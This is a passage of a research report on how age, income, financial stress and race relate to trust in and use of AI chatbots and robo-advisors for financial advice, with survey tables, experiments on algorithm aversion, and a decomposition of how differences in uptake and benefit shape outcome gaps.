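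Young adults use AI chatbots more than any other age group, even though many expect AI to do harm. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of people under 30 use chatbots and 48% expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 23% and 35% of people aged 65 and over. A researcher who surveyed only opinions about AI could therefore wrongly expect older people to use it more.

Men and women differ less, though the surveys disagree on how much. Gottfried and colleagues found that 50% of men and 47% of women use chatbots. Consumer Reports found that 61% of men and 49% of women had actively used an AI tool in the previous three months, a gap that remained after adjusting for age, income, education and race. Women were also more doubtful about AI in financial services, with 18% saying the benefits outweigh the risks, compared with 28% of men.

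### Income and financial strain

Two-thirds of upper-income adults use chatbots, compared with 41% of lower-income adults, according to Gottfried and colleagues. One in five lower-income adults had never heard of chatbots, compared with 4% of upper-income adults. The Financial Health Network found that 9% of upper-income people used AI for financial advice, compared with 5% to 6% of people in other income groups. It also found that 14% of upper-income people trusted AI for this purpose, compared with about 10% of the others.

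Having too little money for one's needs differs from having a low income. Gallup used 37 questions to sort people into "financially fulfilled", "conflicted" and "stressed" groups, and 32% of Americans fell into the stressed group. Kemp reports where people in each group who sought guidance in the past year went for it.

| Source of guidance | Financially stressed | Financially fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
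| AI tools | 21% | 15% |
| Professional financial advisor | 14% | 60% |
| Family | 43% | 19% |
| Friends | 28% | 13% |

Stressed people were more likely to ask AI than to ask a professional, while fulfilled people were four times as likely to ask a professional as to ask AI. The two groups differed by only six points in their use of AI, but by 46 points in their use of advisors. Both groups therefore use AI to a roughly similar extent, and it has not replaced the professional help that fulfilled people have and stressed people mostly lack. A stressed person's alternative to a chatbot is more likely to be a relative than a professional.

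Age, rather than stress, could explain the whole six-point gap. Kemp's percentages are not adjusted for age, and young people, who use AI more, may also be short of money more often. The Financial Health Network, which sorts households into "healthy", "coping" and "vulnerable", found that all three groups used AI for financial advice at about the same rate.

*Retirement Savers and AI Advice*, by Ortiz of Georgetown University's Center for Retirement Initiatives, found a clearer link between financial strain and interest in AI. It used the 2024 National Financial Capability Study, an online survey of 25,539 American adults funded by the FINRA Foundation, the educational arm of the brokerage industry's self-regulator. The survey asked for the first time whether people would be interested in financial advice from AI. About one in five said yes, and about as many didn't know. Among people with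 retirement accounts, interest was higher for those who had heavy debts, spent more than they earned, or had taken loans or emergency withdrawals from their retirement savings. Interest did not differ by income.

This is compatible with the Financial Health Network's finding that richer people use AI more, because interest in AI is different from use. A lower-income saver may be just as willing as a richer one to take advice from AI but less familiar with the tools. Ortiz also studied only people with retirement savings, which excludes many of the poorest households.

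More worryingly, interested savers were also more willing to take financial risks, more likely to own cryptocurrency and more likely to have been victims of fraud. They were more likely to give wrong answers to basic questions about inflation, compound interest and spreading risk, or to say they didn't know. People who can't answer those questions will have trouble noticing when a chatbot answers them badly.

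### Robo-advisors

In March 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,192 American adults online and found that 65% had not heard of robo-advisors (55% were also uninterested in using one, and 10% were interested). Only 4% were using one, and another 4% had used one in the past. Among people who had used a robo-advisor or were interested in one, 49% said they would trust it more than a traditional advisor, though some of the interested people had not heard of robo-advisors before the survey.

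Three years later, 9% of the 854 investors without a human advisor in the YouGov survey of June 2026 had some of their money with a robo-advisor, close to the 8% that Carman and Cook found in their SEC survey. Of these investors, 40% expected a robo-advisor to do better than their own management and 13% expected it to do worse. Compared with a human advisor, 26% expected a robo-advisor to do better, 31% about the same and 19% worse. About a quarter did not know in either case. These people had chosen to invest without a human advisor, or could not get one, so they may think less of human advisors than other investors do.

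The FINRA Foundation's survey of investors has no question about robo-advisors. *Investors in the United States* (Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,861 people who held investments outside retirement accounts in the second half of 2024. The closest question is about the "popular investments" that a trading app displays, which 36% of investors use when deciding what to buy. These displays are a form of automated suggestion, but the app doesn't tailor them to the customer as a robo-advisor would. Among investors who had bought "meme stocks" (shares that become popular on social media), 78% relied on such displays.

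We probably learn little about robo-advisors from surveys about "AI" either, because most people will think of chatbots. Some professionals do too. Bobbi Rebell, a financial planner, told the Associated Press (2026) that "There's no AI that is a fiduciary," which is true of ChatGPT but not of American robo-advisors. If she and the respondents both mean chatbots, the 12% who trust AI for financial advice could include people who would let Wealthfront manage a portfolio.

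### Race and ethnicity

Gottfried and colleagues found that general chatbot use is about the same among Black (49%), Hispanic (49%) and white (46%) adults in the US. The survey had 505 Black respondents, which gives a margin of error of about five points, so the difference could easily be chance. The figure for Asian adults is 70%, but it covers only English speakers. Black adults were less likely than white adults to expect AI to harm society (35% compared with 43%).

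Ortiz found that interest in AI advice was higher among non-white than white retirement savers. But the non-white group includes Asian adults, who use chatbots much more than other groups and could account for the difference even if Black and Hispanic savers were no more interested than white ones. The question also left out whether the advice would come from a bank or a separate tool, which is what people who distrust banks would most want to know. And non-white savers are probably younger on average, so age may explain some of the difference.

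*Trust and Credibility* (Akana and Santucci, 2025) reports a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia survey with separate results for Black and Hispanic respondents. In March and April 2024, Akana and Santucci asked about 5,000 adults to rate their trust in nine sources of financial advice from 1 to 5. The list did not include AI. They calculated "net trust", the percentage who trust a source minus the percentage who do not, separately for people who had and had not used the source. The table shows four of the nine sources.

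| Source of advice | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advisor, non-users | 26 | 23 | 23 |
| Financial advisor, users | 65 | 57 | 76 |
| Employer's service, non-users | 19 | 3 | 1 |
| Employer's service, users | 53 | 42 | 59 |
| Financial websites, non-users | −3 | −13 | −29 |
| Financial websites, users | 47 | 51 | 31 |
| Social media, non-users | −42 | −50 | −69 |
| Social media, users | 35 | 19 | 21 |

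Among people who had never used a given source, Black respondents were the most trusting of all nine sources and white respondents the least. One would expect the reverse if the memory of betrayal by banks had made Black Americans suspicious of financial advice in general. Among people who had used a financial advisor, however, white clients were the most trusting and Hispanic clients the least. Black and Hispanic people may get worse service from advisors, or advisors may attract different kinds of clients in each group. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it did not follow the same people before and after they hired an advisor.

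Akana and Santucci found that net trust in financial advisors was 33 among Black respondents and 37 among white respondents, counting both users and non-users. Most of this gap reflects a difference in use. Users trust advisors much more than non-users do, and 26% of white respondents had used one, compared with 18% of Black respondents. Net trust was 65 among Black users and 26 among Black non-users. If Black respondents had used advisors as often as white respondents, and trust within each group had stayed the same, their overall figure would have been 0.26 × 65 + 0.74 × 26, or about 36.

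There are reasons to be careful with the high trust among Black non-users. They also reported higher trust in sources as different as employers, podcasts and religious groups, so groups may use the five-point scale differently. Young non-users trusted every source more than older ones did, and Akana and Santucci did not adjust their racial comparisons for age.

They also asked whether financial advice from mobile apps and internet-only companies is at least as good as an advisor's, which is their closest question to one about AI advisors. About 33% of Black respondents agreed, compared with 22% of Hispanic and 18% of white respondents. Age alone can't explain this gap. Among people of all races aged 18 to 35, 34% agreed, so nearly every Black respondent would have to be under 36 for age to account for the 33%. Income doesn't explain it either, since richer people were more likely to agree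 and Black Americans have lower incomes on average.

Carman and Cook likewise found that Black respondents used robo-advisors at roughly twice the rate of similar white respondents, and their comparison did adjust for age, income and wealth. Black Americans still see dangers in automated decisions, however. When Consumer Reports asked people to choose up to three priorities for improving financial services, 32% of Black respondents chose less biased decisions, compared with 20% of white respondents. Yet only 43% of Black respondents wanted a human to review a decision after an AI made an error, compared with 51% of white respondents. People who have met bias in human decisions might well doubt that a human reviewer would protect them, though the survey did not ask for reasons.

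All of these racial comparisons are American. Kemp divides the Canadian results by generation and financial strain rather than ethnicity, and the British regulator's finding on trust in AI covers consumers as a whole. Results could be quite different in countries with a different history of banking and discrimination.

Black respondents were about as likely as white respondents to use chatbots, more likely to use robo-advisors and more likely to think that online advice is as good as an advisor's. These results don't fit the idea that people who distrust banks distrust AI for the same reasons. They also don't show that distrust of banks makes people turn to AI, because none of the comparisons links a person's opinion of banks to their opinion of AI. A Black saver who rates an app as highly as an advisor may distrust advisors, like apps or never have been contacted by an advisor.

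Some young investors have described how distrust of financial institutions can go together with a liking for technology. For *Investors of Color in the United States* (2024), Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues held six online focus groups in March 2023 with Black, Hispanic and Asian American investors aged 21 to 34. One Black woman said she distrusted financial institutions because "they never had my back before". Others praised technology for letting them avoid the institutions' staff. A Hispanic woman said she could set up an account on her phone in five minutes, while her parents would have had to call a stranger whom they couldn't trust or check.

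The 2021 survey published with the focus groups fits this account. In it, 65% of Black investors and 58% of Hispanic investors used the popular investments displayed in a trading app, compared with 33% of white investors. Only 141 Black and 145 Hispanic investors responded, but the gaps are probably too large to be due to chance. Lin and colleagues think many of the differences they found are due to age, because over half of white investors were 55 or older and fewer than a quarter of Black investors were. Everyone in the survey and the focus groups already invested, so their answers cannot show how many people don't invest because of distrust.

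## Does distrust of institutions turn people away from AI or toward it?

Some young investors in the FINRA Foundation's focus groups liked apps because they could avoid the staff of institutions they distrusted. But distrust could just as easily turn people away, because someone who thinks that banks cheat their customers may expect the same from a bank's software, or from any company that wants to manage their money.

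### Two accounts

In the carry-over account, people extend their distrust of institutions to AI. Some robo-advisors belong to banks or fund companies, and the best-known chatbots belong to large technology companies, whose managers may seem much like bankers to a wary customer. Algorithms also learn from past data, so someone whose parents were refused a mortgage may expect to be refused by the software too.

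One view is that people who distrust institutions turn to AI to avoid dealing with an employee. They may expect a human advisor to talk down to them, steer them toward a worse product or judge them for being in debt. On this view, they distrust human discretion, which a program seems to lack.

The two accounts predict different things.

| What happens | If distrust carries over | If AI is a way round people |
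|---|---|---|
| A scandal lowers trust in banks | Interest in AI advisors falls | Interest in AI advisors rises |
| The same advice comes from AI or from a human | Distrustful people doubt both | Distrustful people prefer the AI |
| A bank offers the AI advisor | It loses much of its appeal | It keeps its appeal if customers can avoid the staff |
| The service adds a human advisor | Distrustful people gain little | Distrustful people like it less |
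| News spreads that an algorithm discriminated | Distrustful people expected as much | AI loses its advantage over humans |

Each account could be right for different people or products. People's opinions of banks may also have nothing to do with their opinions of AI. Racial comparisons alone can't settle this, because some Black customers trust their bank and some white customers don't, which makes race a poor measure of distrust.

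### When trust in banks falls

The Wells Fargo scandal gives some support to the idea that people who distrust institutions look for ways round them. In 2016 American regulators fined the bank $185 million, and the public learned that it had created millions of fraudulent accounts. Yang (2021), in *Trust as an Entry Barrier*, compared counties where Wells Fargo held a large share of bank deposits with counties where it held a small one, before and after the news. In counties where the bank's share was one standard deviation larger (a typical difference between counties), the probability that a resident trusted banks fell by 10% relative to the average, and the probability that a mortgage borrower chose an online non-bank lender rose by 2%.

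This shift is small. Online lenders had about 8% of the mortgage market in 2016, so a 2% relative increase would take them to roughly 8.2%. But trust is a plausible cause, because mortgage rejection rates barely changed, online lenders did not change their prices, and counties with many JPMorgan Chase deposits saw no similar shift. Other banks also lost borrowers in the affected counties, so people seem to have lost some trust in banks in general.

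Black and Hispanic borrowers, whom Yang grouped together, lost less trust in banks than other borrowers and moved less toward online lenders, perhaps because they already expected little of banks and so learned little from the scandal. However, counties with more non-Republican voters, who also trusted banks less beforehand, reacted more strongly, so low trust does not always lead to a weaker reaction. The study also concerns where people borrow, and a borrower who leaves a bank for an online lender may want to avoid the bank without caring whether a human or an algorithm handles the application.

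Okat, Paaso and Pursiainen (2022), in *Trust in Finance and Consumer Fintech Adoption*, looked at robo-advisors directly, along with cryptocurrency, payment apps and lending between individuals. They tried three methods:

- They asked a representative panel of nearly 5,000 Dutch households whether most banks can be trusted, and which of the products they used or found interesting.
- In an online experiment, they asked a random group of participants about bad experiences with banks and the rest about bad experiences with other firms. The questions about banks lowered trust in finance, though not by much.
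- They commissioned articles for a Finnish investment website on subjects such as banks compensating customers for mis-selling, and counted how many readers then clicked on links about fintech (financial technology) products.

None of the three showed a consistent link between distrust of banks and interest in robo-advisors, in either direction. The Dutch survey reproduced Guiso and colleagues' finding that people who trust banks hold more risky investments, so its question about trust was measuring something real. Okat and colleagues conclude that people may not think of fintech products as finance. They also warn that the online experiment may have been too weak to detect an effect. Readers of an investment website are also not representative of the public.

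The two studies may differ because their customers had different alternatives. Home buyers who stop trusting banks still need a mortgage, so some will go to another kind of lender, while savers who stop trusting banks don't need a robo-advisor and can leave their money where it is. Distrust may therefore push people toward automation mainly for services they can't do without. Another possible reason is that the scandal was a much larger shock than a question about bad experiences.

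### The same words from AI and from a professional

The FINRA Foundation's *The machines are coming (with personal finance information). Do we trust them?* (2024) reports one of the few experiments with separate results for Black respondents. In February 2024, researchers showed four statements about money to 1,033 adults from a panel designed to represent the American population. For each statement, they told half of the respondents that it came from AI and the other half that it came from an individual financial professional, then asked how much they trusted it. Since the wording was identical, any difference in trust between the halves comes from the named source or from chance.

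The statements were plausible but not necessarily accurate. The table shows the percentage who trusted each one.

| Statement | All, told AI | All, told professional | Black, told AI | Black, told professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A house is a good investment for a buyer who will stay at least six years | 57% | 65% | 71% | 49% |
| Stocks will beat bonds by 18–23% in the second half of 2024 | 34% | 33% | not published | not published |
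| Women should hold more stocks than men because they live longer | 30% | 37% | not published | not published |
| Young adults should build emergency savings before clearing all card debt | 49% | 55% | 48% | 69% |

Respondents as a whole trusted the professional more than AI on the statements about houses and women's portfolios. The six-point gap on savings and debt could be due to chance. Black respondents trusted AI more on houses, by 22 points, and the professional more on savings and debt, by 21 points. The FINRA Foundation reports no difference among Black respondents on stocks and bonds, and a fairly consistent advantage for the professional on women's portfolios across racial groups.

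The gaps for Black respondents look large, but few people produced them. The Foundation does not publish the number of Black respondents. If they made up 12% of the sample, there were about 124 of them, or 62 for each source. The standard error of the gap on houses is then

√(0.71 × 0.29 ÷ 62 + 0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 62) ≈ 0.086,

or 8.6 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, about 17 points either way. The true gap on houses could therefore be anywhere from 5 to 39 points in favour of AI, and the gap on savings and debt from 4 to 38 points in favour of the professional.

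The Foundation weighted its results to match the population, which widens these ranges. Its published margin of error for the whole sample is 3.6 points, compared with about 3.05 for a simple random sample of the same size. If the margins for Black respondents grow in the same proportion, they become about 20 points, and the ranges for the two gaps only just exclude zero.

The researchers also compared results by race, sex, age, income and self-rated financial knowledge for each of the four statements. If that came to ten groups, they made 40 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about two "significant" gaps even if the source made no difference. A standard correction for only the four comparisons among Black respondents would require a gap of about 25 points, and neither gap is that large. The Foundation also reports that white respondents trusted the statement on stocks more from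 AI (34%) than from a professional (30%). Even if all 1,033 respondents had been white, the margin of error on that four-point gap would have been nearly six points.

The two gaps for Black respondents almost exactly cancel out, so on average the experiment gives no reason to think that they prefer AI or professionals. It gives somewhat better evidence that the topic matters, because the gaps differ by 43 points, with a margin of error of about 28 points if the answers to the two questions were independent. Black families have often faced discrimination when buying homes, and people who sell houses earn money when someone buys, so distrust of professionals on home buying would make sense. But that explanation came after the result, and the comparison stands out only because it is the most striking of many. Men's preferences also varied by topic. They trusted AI more on stocks (37% against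 27%) and professionals more on women's portfolios (37% against 26%).

The experiment did not measure distrust of banks. The human source was an "individual financial professional", so participants may have pictured an independent planner or a relative rather than a bank. Greater trust was also not always justified. Nobody could have known in February how far stocks would beat bonds in the second half of the year, yet among people who rated their own financial knowledge as high, 48% trusted the prediction when it came from AI, compared with 34% when it came from a professional.

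### Aversion, appreciation and the wording of advice

The best-known early experiments found algorithm aversion. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) describes work from 2015 in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it made no more mistakes than a human. Later researchers also found algorithm appreciation, in which people give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. The task seems to matter, since people trust algorithms more on measurable questions than on matters of opinion.

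Antoniou's model separates two reasons why people might mark down an algorithm. They may believe that it is less able, or they may simply dislike dealing with it. In simplified form,

aversion = w × (believed human ability − believed AI ability) + (dislike of AI − dislike of humans).

The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how much someone relies on beliefs about the source rather than on their own reading of the answer. Suppose a person rates economists 10 points above chatbots for ability and dislikes chatbots 3 points more than economists. If the person can't judge an answer, w is 1 and their aversion to chatbots is 13 points. If their own reading of the answer is as reliable as their beliefs about the source, w is one half and the aversion falls to 8. If they can check the answer fully, w is 0 and only the 3 points of dislike remain. Evidence that a robo-advisor works well could therefore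 win over people who doubt its ability, but not people who dislike talking to machines.

Either part can also favor the algorithm. A customer who believes that human advisors cheat will rate their advice below an algorithm's, and one who hates feeling judged will prefer the machine even if it is no better. If people use AI as a way round institutions they distrust, either the belief or the dislike could be the reason, but meeting an honest advisor would change only the belief.

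To test the model, Antoniou recruited 349 people in the United Kingdom in March 2025 and asked them to judge whether five answers to economic questions were correct. Participants earned 50p for each right judgement. They all saw the same answers, but some read that economists had given them, some that AI chatbots had, and some read nothing about the source. Participants accepted answers attributed to economists and to chatbots about equally often, both on questions with a clear mathematical answer and on policy questions. Gender, age and education made no significant difference to how people rated the chatbots.

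On the questions with clear answers, people accepted more answers when they knew the source, whichever it was. But the experiment had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate preference for humans, so it can't rule one out. Using economists may also be a weak test of trust in humans, since some people may have doubts about economists that they don't have about other experts.

Outside such experiments, AI and human advice usually differ in wording as well as in source. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, separated the two. They had ChatGPT write advice on eight decisions, such as whether to pay off a card debt or take out travel insurance. They then rewrote each piece in the measured tone of a financial planner and the chatty tone of an online forum, keeping the facts and recommendation the same. The 285 American participants saw the advice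 labelled with the correct source, a wrong source or no source.

The wording of the advice mattered more than its stated source. When participants saw all three versions side by side, 47% ranked the planner's style first, 29% the forum's and 24% the AI's. The planner's style was also the favourite among people who saw no source. Telling people that advice came from AI did not significantly change how clear, risky, safe or knowledgeable they found it, but naming an expert made the source seem more knowledgeable.

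A chatbot can write like a planner when asked, so preferring the planner's style doesn't mean preferring humans. Someone who turned to AI to get away from professionals might dislike the professional tone. The study had 41 Black participants, so it could have detected only very large differences between racial groups.

Antoniou found no penalty for AI, and neither did Kapadia and colleagues, but the FINRA Foundation found one on some statements. The findings may differ because people have become used to AI since early 2024. But both later studies recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Two-thirds of Kapadia and colleagues' participants had already used AI for their personal finances, while 5% of the FINRA Foundation's sample used AI when making financial decisions. Experienced users probably have less aversion to AI to start with.

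### What a human advisor changes

A single judgement about a piece of advice shows little about how people feel after years with an algorithm. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied some 55,000 clients of a service run by the fund company Vanguard, in which an algorithm manages the portfolio and a human advisor explains it. They divide algorithm aversion into three parts:

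- discomfort, the continuing unpleasantness of dealing with an algorithm
- pessimism, a low expectation of how well the algorithm will perform
- uncertainty, a lack of confidence in that expectation, whether high or low

In their model, clients update their opinion of the algorithm as results come in. A client leaves when

discomfort + chance factors > (1 − s) × expected result + s × latest result.

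Results are relative to what the client could earn elsewhere, and s is the weight the client puts on the latest result. The less certain clients are, the larger s is. Suppose two clients each have a discomfort of 2 and expect the algorithm to beat their alternative by 3, but it falls short by 4. A confident client with an s of 0.1 now expects 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 4 = 2.3, which is more than the discomfort of 2, and stays. An uncertain client with an s of 0.5 expects 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 = −0.5 and leaves.

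Vanguard assigned new clients to whichever advisor had time for a first call, so the matches were largely random. Greig and colleagues split the advisors into those who kept more of their other clients and those who kept fewer, and compared how often clients left the service.

| Clients who left in a month | Advisor who keeps fewer clients | Advisor who keeps more clients |
|---|---|---|
| After a month when the market did not fall | 0.37% | 0.28% |
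| After a month when the market fell | 0.51% | 0.30% |

In normal months, clients of the advisors who were better at retaining clients left 23% less often. After a market fall, departures rose by 0.013 percentage points among these clients and by 0.136 points among clients of the other advisors, so the increase was about 90% smaller. In the model, this means that a good advisor removes most of the uncertainty.

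The 23% could reflect less discomfort or less pessimism. To separate the two, Greig and colleagues looked at longer-standing clients, who should know how well the algorithm performs, so their pessimism should have faded. Among them, the advisors who were better at retaining clients still reduced departures by 21%. Greig and colleagues therefore conclude that discomfort and uncertainty are the main parts of algorithm aversion.

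These numbers have other possible explanations. Clients who were pessimistic about the algorithm may have left early, so the experienced clients may have been more optimistic from the start. An advisor who talks a nervous client out of selling in a slump may be reassuring them about the stock market rather than the algorithm. Advisors could keep clients through salesmanship as well as explanation, so retention alone doesn't show that clients were helped.

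Every client in this part of the study had a human advisor, so the results show what a better advisor adds but not what happens without one. On average, the clients were 64 years old and had about $758,000 with the service. People who use AI to avoid talking to a human would be unlikely to choose this service, because it required such a conversation. A human advisor might make those people more uncomfortable. Consumer Reports found that Black respondents were less likely than white respondents to want a human to review an AI's error, which is consistent with that possibility, though the finding concerns errors rather than advice.

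An official seal may do little to reassure clients. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance. Some read that a reliable agency had certified the robo-advisor as unbiased, and others that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would respect their preferences. Neither assurance affected trust much, but learning that the investment had succeeded or failed made a substantial difference. People who distrust institutions may well put even less weight on a seal, since an institution awards it, but the experiment did not test this.

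### When an algorithm discriminates

The idea that people turn to AI to get around institutions they distrust depends on their believing that algorithms are less biased than humans. Algorithms aren't always less biased, and many people know it. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 45% of Black and 25% of white respondents considered financial algorithms unfair.

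In one experiment, 380 African Americans read about a car insurer whose algorithm had made a mistake in setting premiums. The mistake either harmed or favoured Black customers. Some participants also learned that the algorithm relied on proxies, traits such as postcode that can stand in for race. On a scale from 1 to 7, attitudes to the insurer averaged 4.2 when the algorithm favoured Black customers, 2.3 when it harmed them for no stated reason, and 1.8 when it harmed them through proxies.

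The cause mattered even more in an experiment with 366 African Americans, who read about a hospital whose facial recognition system made mistakes when letting new doctors into the building. When no cause was given, participants were about as willing to recommend the hospital if the errors harmed Black doctors (4.0 out of 7) as if they favoured them (3.8). When participants learned that the harmful errors came from unrepresentative training data, willingness fell to 3.2. In a third experiment, women were more forgiving of a university whose algorithm disadvantaged women if it had used a statistical rule. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti argue that people object most when an algorithm seems to sort people into groups as a prejudiced human would.

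If they are right, people who turned to an AI advisor to escape prejudice could stop trusting it as soon as they learned that it used proxies for race. But the experiments measured opinions of companies, not willingness to take advice from AI, and included no comparison with a human who discriminated in the same way. Participants might have judged a prejudiced insurance agent even more harshly, in which case AI would keep some of its advantage.

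People also have more control over an algorithm that gives them advice than over one that makes decisions about them. A credit-scoring program can help a lender refuse a loan, and the applicant may never learn why. A chatbot user can ignore the answer, and a robo-advisor's client can withdraw the money. This may explain how Black Americans can be more likely both to think financial algorithms unfair and to use a robo-advisor.

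### What the experiments establish about race

Surveys of who uses AI advisors do not fit the simplest version of the carry-over account, in which Black Americans avoid these tools because banks betrayed their families. The experiments do not establish the way-round account, in which distrust of institutions turns people toward AI. The best direct test, by the FINRA Foundation, found one gap in favour of AI and one in favour of professionals, but neither is reliable enough to support a conclusion. Researchers have studied Hispanic and Asian Americans even less.

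A better experiment would not be difficult. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points, researchers would need about 385 Black respondents for each source of advice, or 770 to compare AI with a professional. A general sample that was 12% Black would need about 6,400 people, six times as many as the FINRA Foundation surveyed, but researchers can recruit Black participants directly, as Sarial-Abi and Giannetti did.

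The researchers would also have to ask about trust in banks beforehand and vary both who owns the advisor and whether it is human or AI. Respondents could receive the same advice from a bank employee, an independent human advisor, a bank's AI or an independent company's AI, a design that would need about 1,540 people. If distrust of banks carries over to their AI, people who distrust banks should give lower ratings to both the bank's employee and its AI. If they see AI as a way to avoid human advisors, they should prefer both AIs, including the bank's, to both humans.

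## How can a difference in trust change a difference in outcomes?

An experiment that established whom people trust would not be enough to show who gains. Suppose one group follows robo-advisors half as often as another because it trusts them less. Whether the first group falls further behind as a result depends on how much the advice would benefit each group. That depends in part on their alternatives, which may be very different. A family that would otherwise keep its savings in a bank account has more to gain from a cheap portfolio than a family that would otherwise pay a human advisor to build a similar one.

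A simple piece of accounting keeps the two things apart:

average gain of a group = u × d

Here u is the share of the group that uses an AI advisor and follows its advice, and d is the average gain per follower over the alternative. Someone who asks a chatbot about index funds and then does nothing doesn't count toward u. If the advice leaves followers worse off, d is negative. This accounting was devised for this report, but it borrows from methods that demographers and economists use to explain differences between groups.

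### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, group A earns 6% a year on its savings and group B earns 4%. An AI advisor then becomes available, and B trusts it half as much as A does.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who use and follow the advice (u) | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Gain per follower (d), in percentage points of yearly return | 1 | 3 |
| Average gain across the whole group (u × d) | 0.30 | 0.45 |

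Group A now earns 6.30% on average and group B 4.45%, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.85. It shrinks because each person who follows the advice in B gains three times as much as one in A, which more than makes up for B having half as many followers.

If the advice helps both groups, the gap narrows whenever

uB ÷ uA > dA ÷ dB.

In the example, dA ÷ dB is one third, so the gap stays the same if B's uptake is one third of A's, or 0.10. The gap widens if B's uptake is lower than that and narrows if it is higher.

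An experiment on a different kind of task suggests how large differences in d can be. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), 1,174 adults in Argentina answered an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, and some were randomly given an AI assistant. The assistant raised the scores of less educated people by 1.24 standard deviations and those of more educated people by 0.83, which cut the gap between the two groups by about three-quarters, from 0.55 to 0.14.

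Treating those gains as d, the break-even is 0.83 ÷ 1.24, or about 0.67. Less educated people would have to use the assistant more than about two-thirds as much as the others for the gap to narrow. The experiment gave both groups the same access, but outside it they may not use AI equally. In the Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues, lower-income Americans were about 0.62 times as likely as upper-income ones to use chatbots. This comparison can't establish what would happen in either country, because the survey figure is for income rather than education and the experiment studied Argentines. But it suggests that ordinary differences in use can be large enough to cancel an advantage of that size.

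### Separating trust from benefit

In the invented example, B gains 0.15 points more than A. That lead combines a loss from B's lower uptake with a larger gain from its higher benefit per follower. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa worked out how to separate such effects, for problems such as how much of the difference between two places' death rates comes from one having older residents. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) explain in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that she weighted each difference by the simple average of the two groups. The method needs only the rates for each group, so a researcher can apply it to published figures without seeing individual records.

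For AI advisors, the two parts are

trust part = (uB − uA) × average d = (0.15 − 0.30) × 2 = −0.30

benefit part = average u × (dB − dA) = 0.225 × (3 − 1) = +0.45.

The trust part is what B loses relative to A because fewer of its members follow the advice, assuming each follower gains the average of 2 points. The benefit part is what B gains relative to A because its followers each get 2 points more, assuming 22.5% of people in both groups follow the advice. The two parts add up to the 0.15-point difference.

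The choice of weights changes the size of each part but not the total. *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (Yu and Elwert, 2023) weights the difference in uptake by the benefit to the disadvantaged group alone. If everyone in B would gain 3 points, B's lower uptake accounts for 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 points of the gap, rather than 0.30. This number is better for deciding whether to spend money on raising B's uptake, because it is what B would gain by matching A's uptake. Kitagawa's averages are better for a neutral description of the gap, because they don't treat either group as the standard.

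The name "trust part" also overstates the role of trust, because people have other reasons not to use an AI advisor, such as Wealthfront's old $5,000 minimum. If half the difference in uptake came from a rule like that, distrust would explain only 0.15 of the 0.30. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) gives an example in its title. Its review of earlier research suggests that people adopt technology largely because they find it useful, so use can rise without a matching rise in trust.

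Where distrust does keep people away, making the systems safer is an alternative to persuading people to trust them. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) argues that people who are more alert to the harms of generative AI may use it less, and so miss out on its benefits for work and learning. On this argument, the unresolved risks create the inequality, and making the systems safer and more accountable would reduce it without women needing to worry less. For financial advice, this would raise both d and u, while a campaign to build trust would raise only u.

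### When distrust protects

Now suppose that B trusts the AI advisor more than A does, and that the advice harms B. In B, 30% of people follow it and each loses 1 point. In A, 15% follow it and each gains 1 point. B's average return falls by 0.30 points and A's rises by 0.15, so the gap widens by 0.45. Distrust would have protected B. The gap would have widened by 0.30 if B had followed the advice only as often as A, and by 0.15 if nobody in B had followed it.

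Kitagawa's split is misleading here. The average d is zero, so the trust part is also zero and the benefit part accounts for the entire 0.45. Yet B would be better off with less trust. We have to use B's own loss per follower to find out how much. The extra 0.15 of B's members who follow the advice lower the group's outcome by 0.15 points.

The same program can help some users and harm others. Researchers gave half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business assistant over WhatsApp and the other half ordinary training guides. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, the assistant had no significant effect on average. Businesses that had been doing well reported gains of more than 15%, while those that had been doing badly ended up nearly 10% worse off. These are effects of being given the assistant, whether or not the owner took its advice, so they correspond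 to u × d rather than d.

The weaker entrepreneurs were more likely than the stronger ones to act on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which cost money without solving the problem. The stronger ones did not ask more questions or get fundamentally different advice. Running a restaurant differs from investing savings, but in this case relying more on the advice probably hurt the people who were already behind.

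Trusting too little can also cost money. *The Right Amount of Trust* (Butler, Giuliano and Guiso, 2009) models an investor who hands money to a partner who may be honest or a cheat. The investor hands over more money when they believe more partners are honest. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of partners are honest, and that an honest partner turns an investment of S dollars into 20 × √S dollars while a cheat returns nothing.

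| Share of partners the investor thinks are honest | Amount invested | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 40% | $16 | $48 |
| 80% (correct) | $64 | $64 |
| 100% | $100 | $60 |

Profit is highest when the belief is correct. The investor who trusts nobody never meets a cheat but also never makes any money.

Butler and colleagues found the same pattern in European survey data, where income was highest among people who rated their trust in others at about 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. People at 0 earned 14% less, and people at 10 earned 7.3% less. More trusting people were also more likely to have been cheated, including by banks. But the level of trust that maximised income was typically above average, so most people who weren't at that level probably trusted too little. These percentages can't be applied to AI advisors, because the survey asked about trust in people generally and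 a person's income depends on far more than investments.

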